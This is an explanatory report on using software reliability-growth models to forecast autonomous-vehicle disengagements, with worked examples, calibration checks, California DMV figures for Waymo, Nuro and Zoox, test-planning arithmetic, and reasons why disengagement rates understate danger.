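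Total disengagements can fall smoothly for a long time even if one of their causes is not improving. Suppose a fleet has the following disengagements in its first 400,000 miles, with software disengagements halving from each stretch to the next and perception disengagements increasing by two.

| Miles | Software | Perception | Total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100,000 | 40 | 4 | 44 | 44 |
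| 100,000–200,000 | 20 | 6 | 26 | 70 |
| 200,000–300,000 | 10 | 8 | 18 | 88 |
| 300,000–400,000 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 103 |

The total has fallen by two-thirds while perception disengagements have more than doubled. A Musa–Okumoto curve with λ0 = 0.00063 per mile and *r* = 0.0154 passes within one disengagement of every running total, so an analyst could not detect the rise in perception disengagements from the fit.

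The forecast becomes inaccurate later. If both trends continue, the total soon starts to rise because few software disengagements are left to remove. Between 700,000 and 800,000 miles, the fitted curve predicts about 8 disengagements, but the fleet would have about 18, nearly all caused by perception.

Fitting a separate curve to each cause would reveal the problem, but each curve would be fitted to fewer events. This approach would also depend on companies labelling causes consistently from year to year. If engineers began to record some software problems under another heading, the software curve would improve even if the car had not changed.

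*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a related loss of detail, in which a safety monitor's records show that it failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a hazard. Salako and Muhammad found that an assessor who tries to use such records conservatively can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. An analyst therefore cannot rely on cautious assumptions alone to make up for missing causes.

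### Confounders of the mileage scale

The fits also depend on miles driven in California being a reasonable measure of testing. Merkel points out that Waymo also tested on a private test ground and in simulation, and was moving much of its road testing to Arizona towards the end of the period. Engineers presumably applied the fixes from all this testing to the California cars too.

A forecast can be accurate despite this. Suppose a company always does half its driving in California, and the whole programme follows a Musa–Okumoto curve. The California driving then follows the same kind of curve, with the same λ0 and twice the *r*. For the invented car with *r* = 0.005, miles per disengagement would rise by 10 for every 1,000 miles in California, compared with 5 for every 1,000 miles overall. An analyst could therefore forecast the California disengagements correctly without knowing anything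 about the other half.

The share changes when a company moves its testing to Arizona. Each mile in California then comes with more fixes from elsewhere, so the California rate should fall faster than the earlier months suggest, and a forecast based on those months would predict too many disengagements. Merkel's forecast for Waymo predicted too few, so the move to Arizona cannot explain the error on its own. Harder routes or chance might explain it.

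The same reasoning applies to simulation. Merkel suggests that it may amplify road testing, because engineers often simulate many variations of a disengagement that happened on the road. Mileage remains a fair measure of the total effort if each road mile leads to about the same amount of simulation, but not if the company doubles its simulation budget halfway through. Merkel leaves the question open because the companies published little about this work.

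Changes in routes usually have the opposite effect. A company is likely to start in easy conditions and add heavier traffic, worse weather and poorer roads as the car improves. Merkel also notes that testers may return to the conditions in which they found a problem to check the fix, which can raise the disengagement rate for a while. In both cases, the rate may stay flat or increase even though the software is getting better.

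Disengagement trends can reverse abruptly. Consumer Watchdog, using DMV data, reports that Nuro had 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles in 2024 and 244 in 157,561 miles in 2025, so its miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 to 646. At the 2024 rate, Nuro would have had about 77 disengagements in 2025, so chance cannot plausibly explain the difference. Possible causes include worse software, harder streets, a different vehicle and more cautious safety drivers. A Musa–Okumoto curve fitted to the earlier years could not have predicted the reversal, because the failure rate in that model never rises.

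The reports give the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles driven, so an analyst can't correct for routes by calculating separate rates for city streets and freeways. Hong and colleagues would also have liked to know the vehicle model and the car's speed at each disengagement.

The reports also omit software versions. Jäger and colleagues had to assume that all the cars in their software analysis ran the same version and received any updates together. If half the fleet was running a new release, the fitted curve describes a mixture of two versions, and its latest rate may not be accurate for either. Pan and colleagues recommend recording the version with each failure and the distance driven, so that analysts can compare the rates before and after a fix.

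## Checking the forecasts against what happened

A growth model can fit past disengagements closely and still forecast badly, so Zhao and colleagues tested how well their models predicted disengagements that had not been used to fit them. They took Waymo's 528 disengagements in order and, after each one, fitted eight growth models to the record up to that point. Each model gave a probability distribution for the distance to the next disengagement. They summarised it by its median, the distance that the fleet has an even chance of exceeding, and compared the forecast with the actual distance.

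They published results for five of the models, which they chose because the results differed enough to illustrate the method. Goel–Okumoto gave longer medians than the others, while Littlewood and Littlewood–Verrall gave shorter ones. An analyst cannot tell which model is right from a single gap, and has to look at the errors of many forecasts together. If the true median is 5,000 miles and the gaps are exponential, as in a Poisson process, about one gap in eight will be shorter than 1,000 miles.

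### Are the stated probabilities right?

Zhao and colleagues used a graph called a u-plot to check each model's calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often the events happened. Once the next disengagement has occurred, the forecast gets a score, *u*, equal to the probability the model had given to a disengagement within the number of miles it actually took. If the model gave a 30% chance of a disengagement within 1,030 miles and it came at 1,030 miles, *u* is 0.30.

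If the stated probabilities are right, a tenth of the scores should be 0.1 or less, half should be 0.5 or less, and so on. The u-plot shows the fraction of scores that fall at or below each value from 0 to 1. For a well-calibrated model, the plot runs close to the diagonal.

This invented example has five disengagements. Each forecast is an exponential distribution, so when the forecast median is *M* miles and the actual gap is *x* miles, the score is $u = 1-2^{-x/M}$.

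| Disengagement | Forecast median (miles) | Actual gap (miles) | *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,030 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 2,100 | 320 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 2,200 | 3,820 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 2,400 | 770 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 2,500 | 2,160 | 0.45 |

Four of the five scores are 0.45 or less, so the u-plot has a height of 0.8 at 0.45, well above the diagonal. The gaps tended to be shorter than the model predicted, so the model was too optimistic. A pessimistic model would have most of its scores near 1, and its plot would fall below the diagonal.

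Five forecasts are far too few to be sure of this. With a perfectly calibrated model, at least four of five gaps would still fall short of the predicted medians about 19% of the time. With 528 forecasts, a well-calibrated model's plot would usually stay within about 0.06 of the diagonal, so a persistent bias is much easier to detect.

On the Waymo data, the u-plots showed that most of the models were systematically biased. Goel–Okumoto was too optimistic, and Littlewood and Littlewood–Verrall were too pessimistic. Musa–Okumoto was the best calibrated.

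This is better evidence for Musa–Okumoto than a close fit to past totals, but it is limited because the disengagements were placed at random within each month. Waymo reported more than 20 disengagements a month in its first reporting period and about five a month in 2017, so most of the gaps between them fell within a single month, and the random placement gave those gaps their roughly exponential pattern. The u-plot is therefore a fairly good test of whether a model matched the changing monthly rate, but it is little help in judging whether real disengagements come in clusters.

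### Correcting new forecasts by past errors

If a model has been too optimistic in a consistent way, an analyst can use its u-plot to correct the next forecast. This is recalibration. Suppose the model gives a probability *F*(*x*) that the next disengagement will come within *x* miles. The corrected probability is

$$F^{*}(x) = G\bigl(F(x)\bigr)$$

where *G* is a curve drawn through the u-plot. If gaps to which the model gave a 30% chance have actually happened half the time, the correction replaces 30% with 50%.

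For the invented example, the analyst first sorts the five scores and joins them with straight lines:

| Model's probability | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected probability | 0 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1 |

The steps are sixths because five scores divide the range into six intervals. With fifths, the corrected probability would already reach 1 at 0.70, and the forecast would assign zero probability to any longer gap.

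Suppose the model's next median is 2,600 miles. The corrected median is the distance at which the model's cumulative probability is 0.30, because the table maps 0.30 to 0.50. For an exponential forecast that distance is about 1,340 miles, so the correction cuts the median almost in half. This figure deserves limited trust because it is based on only five past errors. Each correction should also use only errors from before the forecast it corrects, or the test will make the model look more accurate than it is.

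Recalibration brought the five models' medians for Waymo closer together and greatly reduced the bias of most of them. It did slightly worse with Musa–Okumoto, whose corrected forecasts were a little more pessimistic than the originals. Recalibration can improve an already well-calibrated model only a little, and it adds some noise.

The method also assumes that a model will keep making the same kind of error. If a model's forecasts have been too short for two years, recalibration will lengthen them. If the fleet then moves to harder streets, the correction will push the forecasts in the wrong direction until enough new errors have accumulated.

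### Which model forecasts better?

A model can have a good u-plot and still be of little use. For example, it might forecast a median of 4,000 miles throughout a programme in which the true median rises from 2,000 to 8,000. Its early forecasts would be too optimistic and its later ones too pessimistic, but the u-plot pools them, so the errors can largely cancel.

To compare overall accuracy, Zhao and colleagues used the probability density that each model had given to the gap that then occurred. The density is high if the model considered gaps of about that length likely. For two models A and B, they divided A's density by B's after each disengagement and multiplied the ratios together:

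$$\text{PLR}_k = \prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{g^{A}_{i}(x_i)}{g^{B}_{i}(x_i)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the *i*th gap, and $g_i$ is the density the model predicted for it from the earlier gaps. PLR stands for prequential likelihood ratio, where "prequential" means that each prediction comes before its outcome. If the product keeps growing, A is generally the better forecaster.

Suppose model A forecasts exponential gaps with an average of 2,000 miles and model B forecasts them with an average of 4,000. If the first gap is 1,000 miles, the probability density A gave it is 1.56 times the density B gave it. A second gap of 5,000 miles favours B, and the running product of these ratios drops to 0.89. A third gap of 1,500 miles raises it to 1.23. Because the product can change direction over a few events, only a long, steady rise is much evidence that A forecasts better.

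After the 400th Waymo disengagement, four of the recalibrated models were generally more accurate than recalibrated Goel–Okumoto, whose predictions remained too optimistic. The advantage of each of the four grew at the same pace, so the test gave no reason to prefer one of them. Their predictions for the next million miles can still differ, because disengagements eventually stop under Littlewood's model but not under the other three.

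The ranking could also change with more data. Zhao and colleagues warn that other growth models have been ahead for a while and then fallen behind, and they recommend checking accuracy continuously.

### The estimate of 7,000 to 8,000 miles

Using the four models that agreed, Zhao and colleagues estimated that the current median distance to the next disengagement was about 7,000 to 8,000 miles. Waymo (2019) reported an average of one disengagement per 11,017 miles for 2018. A few very long gaps between disengagements can raise the average above the median. If the gaps are exponentially distributed, the median is the average multiplied by ln 2, or about 0.693. Dividing the estimate by 0.693 gives an average of about 10,100 to 11,500 miles, a range that includes Waymo's figure.

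How impressive this is depends on when the data ended, and the study's numbers are inconsistent. It describes 51 months of testing, which would run from September 2014 to November 2018. Waymo's first report listed 341 disengagements, WonderHowTo's *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition on Every Single* gives 124 for the next year, and the mileage and rate that Waymo published for 2017 imply 63. These add up to exactly the study's total of 528, but they cover only 39 months. The 2018 report would have added more than 100.

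If the data ended in November 2017, the yearly average had reached only 5,595 miles per disengagement by then, and the models successfully predicted that it would roughly double. If the data included 2018, the estimate mostly describes driving the models had already been fitted to. The count of 528 makes the earlier date more likely, but the count could also be a mistake in the study.

Either way, this is one comparison, and the 2018 figure is uncertain. Assuming a Poisson process, about 110 disengagements in the year give a 95% range of roughly 9,100 to 13,400 miles per disengagement, so forecasts somewhat outside 10,100 to 11,500 would also have been consistent with the 2018 figure.

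### Waymo's record to 2025

Seven more years of reports allow a much harder test. The yearly averages for 2019 and 2020 come from The Robot Report, which also covered the 2023 data in *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024). The 2021 count is from *California autonomous cars miles disengagement waymo cruise 2021*, and the 2025 figures are from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*. None of these sources gives Waymo's result for 2022, and the 2024 result can only be bounded. Consumer Watchdog says the rate improved in 2025, and California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) puts all companies' driving with safety drivers at 3.9 million miles.

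The last column shows how far chance alone could plausibly have moved each result, assuming a Poisson process. Waymo's monthly counts have varied more than that assumption implies, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

| Year to November | Automated miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (from September 2014) | 424,000 | 341 | 1,244 | 1,120–1,390 |
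| 2016 | 636,000 | 124 | 5,128 | 4,300–6,170 |
| 2017 | 352,000 | 63 | 5,595 | 4,370–7,280 |
| 2018 | 1.2 million | about 110 | 11,017 | 9,100–13,400 |
| 2019 | 1.45 million | 110 | 13,219 | 11,000–16,100 |
| 2020 | 629,000 | 21 | 29,945 | 19,600–48,400 |
| 2021 | 2.3 million | 292 | about 8,000 | 7,100–9,000 |
| 2022 | – | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 3.67 million | 212 | 17,311 | 15,100–19,900 |
| 2024 | at most 3.9 million | – | below 19,234 | – |
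| 2025 | 3.35 million | 174 | 19,234 | 16,600–22,400 |

The 2023 row leaves out 1.19 million miles that Waymo drove with nobody at the wheel. Including them without changing the number of disengagements would raise the average to about 22,900 miles per disengagement. Consumer Watchdog does not say whether its 2025 mileage includes driverless miles, so the apparent improvement from 2023 to 2025 may depend on which miles were counted.

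A single smooth growth curve does not fit this record well. A Musa–Okumoto curve fitted by maximum likelihood to the first five yearly totals has λ0 of about 0.002 and *r* of about 0.005. It fits some of those five years poorly, with about 159 disengagements expected in 2016 against 124 reported, and 84 expected in 2019 against 110 reported. Given the miles Waymo later drove, the curve predicts about 28 disengagements for 2020, reasonably close to the actual 21, but about 78 for 2021, when Waymo reported 292.

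The curve had predicted much of the large jump from 2019 to 2020. In 2020, when the pandemic interrupted testing, Waymo drove less than half as far as in 2019, but no source shows that this changed the disengagement rate. With only 21 disengagements, the true average could have been below 20,000 or above 45,000 miles per disengagement.

Chance cannot explain the increase in Waymo's disengagements in 2021. Even at the highest rate in the 2020 range, 2.3 million miles would have produced about 120 disengagements. Waymo attributed the increase to a new vehicle, the Jaguar I-Pace, according to *California autonomous cars miles disengagement waymo cruise 2021*. IDTechEx's *California DMV Disengagement Stats Are In* (2022) points instead to a large increase in Waymo's testing in San Francisco, and speculates that dense traffic, cyclists and pedestrians made driving harder.

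Cruise had tested in San Francisco from the start, and IDTechEx reports that Cruise's miles per disengagement rose by 46% in the same year, to 41,700. The city's streets had therefore not become harder for everyone. Waymo was new to much of the city and was also using a new car, so either change could still explain its result. Yearly totals cannot separate these explanations, and an analyst would need disengagement counts and mileage for each vehicle model in each city.

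A test manager could have noticed the problem before the annual report. The fitted curve predicts three or four disengagements in 100,000 miles, while the average rate for 2021 implies 12 or 13. The fleet drove that distance in a little over two weeks at its 2021 pace. The manager could then have fitted a new curve to the data from after the change, though there would have been few disengagements to estimate it from.

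After 2021 the average recovered, reaching 17,311 in 2023, well outside the range for 2021. The evidence for further progress is weak. The disengagement rate was 10% lower in 2025 than in 2023, but the 95% range for that change runs from a fall of about 26% to a rise of about 10%. The average may also have dipped in 2024, when it was lower than in 2025.

The setting also kept changing during these years. According to the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Waymo opened its public service in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023. Its driverless mileage in San Francisco grew from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024. This expansion has no measured effect on the test figures, but a forecaster could hardly assume that the 2025 tests sampled the same driving as the 2021 tests.

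### Nuro and Zoox

Nuro's record is hard to describe as reliability growth. *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data* lists 34 disengagements in 68,762 miles for the company in 2019, or one every 2,022 miles. In 2024 the average was almost the same, at 2,044 miles. It then fell to 646 in 2025, a drop that chance cannot explain. Consumer Watchdog presents the drop as evidence against Nuro's technology, but gives no information about why it happened.

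Zoox has much better averages, but they are based on far fewer events. In 2019 its cars had about one disengagement every 1,700 miles, according to Claims Journal (2020). By 2023 the average had reached 177,602 miles, but The Robot Report notes that there were only four disengagements. The 95% range for that average is about 69,000 to 650,000 miles.

In 2025 Zoox reported 20 disengagements in 1,213,646 miles, an average of 60,682 miles per disengagement, with a range of about 39,000 to 99,000. The average was two-thirds lower than in 2023, but the ranges for the two years overlap. If the true rate had been the same in both years, there would have been about a 3% chance of four or fewer of the combined 24 disengagements falling in 2023. A real deterioration is therefore fairly likely, though much less certain than for Nuro. At its 2019 rate, Zoox would have had about 700 disengagements in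 2025, so the long-term improvement is clear.

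## Using forecasts to plan a test programme

A test manager usually works back from a target, such as 20,000 miles per disengagement, to the amount of driving it will take. The Musa–Okumoto model makes this easy because miles per disengagement rise in a straight line with the miles driven. To reach a target of *T* miles per disengagement, the fleet must drive a total of

$$\tau_T=\frac{T-1/\lambda_0}{r}$$

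The hypothetical car with λ0 = 0.002 and *r* = 0.005 started at 500 miles per disengagement and reached 5,500 after a million miles. According to the formula, reaching a target of 20,000 would take (20,000 − 500)/0.005, or 3.9 million miles in total, so the fleet has 2.9 million left to drive.

Engineers will have to investigate the disengagements that happen along the way. If the car now drives $T_0$ miles per disengagement, the expected number is

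$$\frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{T}{T_0}=200\times\ln\frac{20{,}000}{5{,}500}\approx 258$$

### Cars, drivers and engineers

*A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) converts a required mileage into years by dividing it by the miles a company can test in a year, counting both simulated and real miles. For the invented car, only road miles should count, because its λ0 and *r* come from road driving and a simulated mile might reveal far more or far fewer faults than a road mile.

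Zheng and colleagues assume in some of their test plans that a car drives 210 miles a day. At that pace, 2.9 million miles would take about 13,800 car-days. If each car drives 250 days a year, a fleet of about 55 would finish in a year.

The assumed daily distance is ambitious. In the records that Hong and colleagues studied, Waymo's 123 cars averaged about 30 miles each per calendar day, although some may not have been in use for the whole two years. At 30 miles a day, every day of the year, the manager would need about 265 cars.

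At an average of 25 miles per hour with one safety driver per car, the remaining distance takes 116,000 hours of supervision. If each driver supervises for 1,400 hours a year, the programme needs about 83 drivers for the year.

The engineering workload is uneven. The table assumes that each disengagement takes 40 hours to investigate and fix, that each engineer works 425 hours a quarter, and that the fleet drives the same distance every quarter.

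| Quarter | Expected disengagements | Engineers needed | Miles per disengagement at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 9.5 | 9,125 |
| 2 | 67 | 6.3 | 12,750 |
| 3 | 50 | 4.7 | 16,375 |
| 4 | 40 | 3.8 | 20,000 |

A manager who hires six engineers, the average number needed over the year, will have a backlog of unfixed faults by spring. Those faults will keep causing disengagements, so the rate will fall more slowly than the curve predicts.

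Doubling the fleet to finish in six months can have the same effect. If a fix takes six weeks to reach the cars, a fleet of 55 drives about 335,000 miles with the known fault, and a fleet of 110 drives about 670,000. The formula treats those extra miles as if they brought the usual improvement.

### Planning with a range

The required mileage depends mostly on *r*. With the same starting rate, the total is 4.9 million miles if *r* is 0.004 and 3.25 million if it is 0.006. The fleet of 55 would finish about four months late in the first case and nearly three months early in the second. Halving the starting rate, λ0, changes the total by only 100,000 miles.

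The car's record limits the error in *r*. With 480 disengagements in a million miles, a maximum likelihood estimate of *r* has a standard error of about 8%, which gives a 95% range of roughly 3.3 to 4.6 million miles for the total. Another million miles of testing would narrow that range only to about 3.5 to 4.4 million.

These ranges assume that the model is right. Goel–Okumoto and Duane curves can both match the car's 480 disengagements and its current rate, but Goel–Okumoto forecasts that the car needs 0.8 million more miles and Duane forecasts 7 million. The manager can probably reject both, because the car had about 139 disengagements in its first 100,000 miles, while Goel–Okumoto implies about 92 and Duane about 200.

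Other departures from the model are much harder to spot. Suppose safety drivers take over once every 30,000 miles for reasons engineers cannot fix. To reach 20,000 miles per disengagement overall, fixable disengagements must then fall to one in 60,000 miles. A Musa–Okumoto curve with this constant rate added can match the car's current disengagement total and rate, and it stays within about 15 disengagements of the original curve over the first million miles. But under the new curve, the car needs about 9.4 million test miles in total to reach the target, instead of 3.9 million.

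It therefore makes sense to commit money in stages. The manager might book cars and drivers for the next 2.3 million miles, the low end of the range, and pay for an option on another 1.3 million. Each month, an analyst adds the new miles and disengagements, refits the constants and recalculates the distance to the target. One month's data rarely changes the estimate much, but if the estimate moves in the same direction for several months, the manager has a reason to take up the option early or cancel it.

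The manager also has to decide how sure to be of reaching the target. At 3.9 million miles, there would still be about an even chance that the true rate was worse than one disengagement in 20,000 miles. Merkel points out that an analyst can instead calculate how much testing is needed to bring the upper confidence limit on the rate below the target. For the invented car, at 95% confidence, that is about 4.2 million miles.

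### Tests with a pass mark

Sometimes a manager needs a pass/fail test of the fleet, for example before moving to the next stage of the programme. Zheng and colleagues worked out how to design one from historical data. Their plans specify the number of cars, the number of days and the most disengagements the fleet can have and still pass.

They fitted a Weibull growth curve to California records from December 2017 to November 2019, mainly Waymo's. Using Bayesian inference with fairly flat priors, they drew 1,001 plausible sets of constants for the curve and used them to compare test plans by duration, chance of passing, consumer's risk and producer's risk. The consumer's risk is the probability that a fleet that passes has too high a disengagement rate. The producer's risk is the probability that a fleet that fails was good enough.

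For a test of fixed length, allowing more disengagements lowers the producer's risk but raises the consumer's. Reducing both risks requires a longer, more expensive test that allows more disengagements.

For their first set of plans, Zheng and colleagues assumed a constant disengagement rate. They treated a rate of 0.016 or more per car-day as too high and 0.013 or less as good enough. At 210 miles a day, these limits equal about one disengagement per 13,100 miles and one per 16,200 miles. The team kept the consumer's risk at or below 8.6% and discarded any plan that another plan matched or beat on every remaining criterion. This left 51 plans, one for each allowance from 0 to 50. They recommend choosing among these according to the manager's priorities, and give three examples.

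| Priority | Car-days | Disengagements allowed | Producer's risk | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producer's risk of at most 10% | 1,302 | 21 | 9.9% | 76.3% |
| At most 1,000 car-days | 965 | 15 | 13.8% | 71.0% |
| At most 10 disengagements | 687 | 10 | 18.2% | 63.7% |

Allowing no disengagements makes for the shortest test, but the fleet would have only about a 25% chance of passing.

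These plans depend heavily on the historical record. A fleet with a true rate of exactly 0.016 would pass the 1,302-day test about 57% of the time. The consumer's risk is still only 8.6%, because the earlier data make such a high rate unlikely. That figure is less reliable if the software or the streets have changed since those data were collected. The test would still detect a large deterioration, since a fleet with Waymo's 2021 rate of about one disengagement in 8,000 miles would have only about a 1% chance of passing.

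In a second set of plans, the disengagement rate keeps falling. Five cars drive 200 miles a day each, and the consumer's risk can be up to 13%. One plan lasts 157 days, allows 11 disengagements and gives a 70% chance of passing. Another lasts 252 days, allows 19 and gives an 81% chance. Under both plans, the limit applies to the fleet's average rate over two years from the start of the test. Most of that period comes after the test, so a fleet could pass partly because of improvements its engineers have not yet made.

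### Errors and alarms

Planning can tolerate a fair amount of forecast error because disengagements are frequent. The invented fleet of 55 should have about 40 in the next month, so a badly wrong forecast becomes obvious within weeks. The error wastes money or time, for example through idle cars, overtime for engineers or a four-month launch delay, but it does not expose anyone to an unsupervised car as long as the safety drivers stay at the wheel until the company has separate evidence of safety.

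The manager can also use the forecast to set an alarm. The fleet should have about 10 disengagements in the next week. Suppose the manager orders a review after any week with 18 or more. If the forecast is right, chance will cause a false alarm about once in 70 weeks. If a bad software release has doubled the disengagement rate, the chance of an alarm is 70% in the first week and about 90% within two. The manager has to lower the threshold over the year as the expected number of disengagements falls.

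A stalled programme takes longer to detect. If fixes stop helping and the car stays at 5,500 miles per disengagement, the fleet will have about 44 disengagements in the first month instead of the expected 40, a difference that could easily be chance. After three months, it will have had about 132 instead of 101, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The manager should therefore watch the running total as well as the weekly count.

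Unusually low disengagement counts are also worth investigating. The software may have improved faster than expected, but the cars may also have spent more time on easy roads, or the safety drivers may have become slower to intervene.

### Growth curves in defence

Defence programmes have used growth models to plan tests for decades, with mixed results. According to the US National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), the Pentagon's test office reported on 52 major defence systems between 2006 and 2011. Half of them missed their reliability thresholds, but all 52 went into full-rate production.

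*Reliability Growth Guidance*, from the same test office (DOT&E), describes how programmes should use these curves. A programme draws a planning curve in advance, then plots a tracking curve from its test results. It updates the plan at each major milestone, and may have to show that its estimated reliability is on or above the planning curve before it can start the next test. *MIL-HDBK-189C*, a US Department of Defense handbook on reliability growth, likewise describes reallocating resources based on how assessed reliability compares with the plan.

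Defence planners also aim higher than the requirement. In an example from the National Research Council, the system must run for 65 hours between failures, but the plan is to reach 90 hours by the end of development. The planners expect this to drop to 81 hours in operational testing, where new kinds of failure may appear. The remaining margin makes the test more likely to demonstrate the required 65 hours with confidence. With the same 90-to-65 ratio of goal to requirement, the invented car would need to aim for about 27,700 miles per disengagement, which would raise its total from 3.9 to 5.4 million miles.

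The National Research Council considers growth models reasonable for estimating, before development begins, how much testing a system will need. The assumed rate of improvement should be plausible, for example because similar systems have achieved it. The Council recommends reviewing such histories to budget a reserve in case the plan is too optimistic. It also accepts the models for tracking progress, if their assumptions hold. But it does not support using them to predict when a system will reach its requirement without thorough validation for that purpose, and it expects that such validation would usually show that they cannot predict beyond the very near future. For software, the Council sees "at best, limited use" in these predictions, mainly because fixes can introduce new defects.

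By this standard, the 3.9 million miles are a rough planning figure, and only the forecast for the next month or so is reliable enough for scheduling work. The evidence from California mostly supports that caution. Zhao and colleagues tested their models one disengagement ahead, whereas the hypothetical plan requires a forecast 258 disengagements ahead. Over a longer range, the curve fitted to Waymo's early totals gave a very poor forecast for 2021.

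The National Research Council recommends basing acceptance on tests of the system itself. Before delivering prototypes, a contractor should provide test data that support a statistically valid estimate of reliability in line with the requirement. Near the end of development, the full system should meet the requirement in a test that resembles actual use. If it later falls short in operational testing, the department should not field it without formally reviewing the consequences. Staying close to the planning curve is not enough, because the tests along the way may have been easier than real use.

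The National Research Council suggests that a large departure from the planning curve could trigger an in-depth review of the programme. Reviewers can estimate the system's growth potential, which is the best reliability it could reach if engineers found and fixed every problem they intend to fix. If the invented car had an unfixable takeover every 30,000 miles, it could never do better than 30,000 miles per disengagement. If its target were 40,000, more testing of the same kind would waste money.

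### When routes change

Even a short-range forecast can fail when the driving changes. Suppose the manager moves half of the invented car's miles to a city centre where the disengagement rate is three times as high. The overall rate doubles, so the fleet has about 80 disengagements in a month instead of 40. The manager could not tell from the total alone whether the change of location or a bad software release caused the increase.

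The National Research Council describes a system whose engineers find and fix faults in a cold environment before testing it in a hot one. Its measured reliability may then fall even though the design has improved. The panel thinks that using a separate growth curve for each environment may be going too far. When a test fleet moves into a city, a simpler precaution is to keep some cars on the old routes. If their disengagement rate stays on the growth curve while the rate in the city is high, the new streets are the likely cause.

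A model can also fit badly because of how a company releases fixes. If engineers save them for one large update, the rate falls in steps rather than smoothly. When changing configurations have caused a poor fit, CSIAC (2013), a US defence information centre, advises against using a tracking model to assess the latest version or extrapolate to a future milestone, and suggests a projection method instead. According to the National Research Council, such methods rely on estimates, often from experts, of how effective each fix will be, so they also depend on an uncertain assumption.

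A forecast that doesn't account for a change of vehicle or streets can underestimate the engineering work needed. At 40 hours per disengagement, Waymo's 2021 total would have required about 11,700 hours of work, compared with 3,100 under the fitted curve.

A manager who knows the routes are about to change can run a small pilot first. In the invented city centre, 50,000 miles would bring about 27 disengagements, enough to estimate the new starting rate to within roughly 40%. The pilot would provide little information about how quickly that rate will fall. The manager could use *r* from the old routes for a first budget, then replace it with an estimate from the city once the fleet has driven there for a few months.

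## Why the disengagement rate does not measure danger

A test manager can use a disengagement forecast to staff a programme without knowing how many of the disengagements prevented a crash. Someone assessing the car's safety needs to know that number, and also how many dangerous situations occurred without a disengagement.

Let *h* be the number of hazardous events per 100,000 miles, meaning situations in which the automated system's behaviour would probably have led to a crash had nobody intervened. Let *c* be the fraction of these that the car's monitoring or the safety driver catches in time, and *u* the number of unnecessary takeovers over the same distance. The number of disengagements is then

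$$d = hc + u$$

and the number of hazardous events that nobody catches is *h*(1 − *c*). In this invented case, the same fleet is tested in two different years:

| Per 100,000 miles | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous events | 10 | 12 |
| Fraction caught | 90% | 60% |
| Hazardous events caught | 9 | 7.2 |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 20 | 1 |
| Disengagements | 29 | 8.2 |
| Hazardous events missed | 1 | 4.8 |

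The disengagement rate falls by 72%, but hazardous events increase by 20% and missed hazardous events increase almost fivefold. The company could truthfully report an improvement from about 3,400 to 12,200 miles per disengagement. A growth model might forecast that improvement well and pass the calibration checks, because those checks compare its forecasts with disengagements.

During testing, the danger comes from the missed events. Once the company removes the safety driver, the danger depends on all 12 hazardous events and on how many of them the car can handle by itself. The later car is probably more dangerous in both situations.

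An analyst cannot work out *h* from the disengagement rate alone, because the equation has three unknowns. Even if the analyst knew that one of the 8.2 disengagements was unnecessary, the other 7.2 could come from 8 hazardous events with 90% caught, or from 24 with 30% caught. The number of missed events would be 0.8 in the first case and 16.8 in the second.

Zhao and colleagues give examples of both kinds of error. Drivers sometimes take over because they doubt the car can handle an unfamiliar traffic pattern, or because the ride is uncomfortable. At other times, neither the car nor the driver recognises a danger and only luck prevents a crash, so the disengagement count does not include the event.

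An analyst could still use the trend if these errors stayed constant. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is unlikely, because the driver's ability to supervise changes as the software improves.

### How better software can weaken supervision

A driver who rarely has to intervene may watch the road less closely and notice a hazard later. The driver may also trust the car more and wait to see whether it will brake by itself. Zhao and colleagues expect both effects to make drivers less able to start a disengagement when one is needed.

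Safety drivers now get very little practice at taking over. A driver who works 1,400 hours a year at an average of 25 miles per hour supervises 35,000 miles. At Waymo's average disengagement rate for its first reporting period, that driver would have had about 28 disengagements a year, compared with fewer than two at its 2025 rate.

The fraction of hazards that drivers catch can also fall when they are as alert as before. Suppose they catch 95% of obvious hazards, such as a car running a red light, and 50% of subtle ones. With eight obvious and two subtle hazards per 100,000 miles, they catch 86% overall. Engineers then fix most of the obvious problems, leaving one obvious hazard and two subtle ones, and the drivers catch only 65%. The number caught falls by 77%, but the number missed falls by only 25%, from 1.4 to 1.05 per 100,000 miles.

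The direct evidence on safety drivers comes from the early California reports, which included the time between an alarm and the driver taking control. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016) analysed these times for September 2014 to November 2015. Only Google, whose project later became Waymo, and Mercedes-Benz reported them precisely enough. The average for system failures was 0.83 seconds at Google and 0.84 at Mercedes-Benz. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about 37 feet in that time.

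Drivers' reaction times tended to increase with the total distance a company had driven. The correlation was 0.161 for Google and 0.122 for Mercedes-Benz. Dixit and colleagues attribute the increase to growing trust in the cars. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), added another year of reports and found similar correlations of 0.19 and 0.11.

These relationships are weak. Distance driven accounts for less than 4% of the variation in reaction times, and the two studies share much of their data. Neither followed individual drivers, so new staff or a different mix of failures might explain the increase. Trust is also an odd explanation for the Mercedes-Benz results, since the company's cars averaged almost one disengagement per mile in the first period.

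The measurements also start at the alarm, so they leave out the time a driver needs to notice a problem when no alarm sounds. A driver could respond to every alarm within a second and still miss a cyclist whom the car hasn't detected. California stopped requiring reaction times in 2018, so we cannot tell from later reports whether the increase continued.

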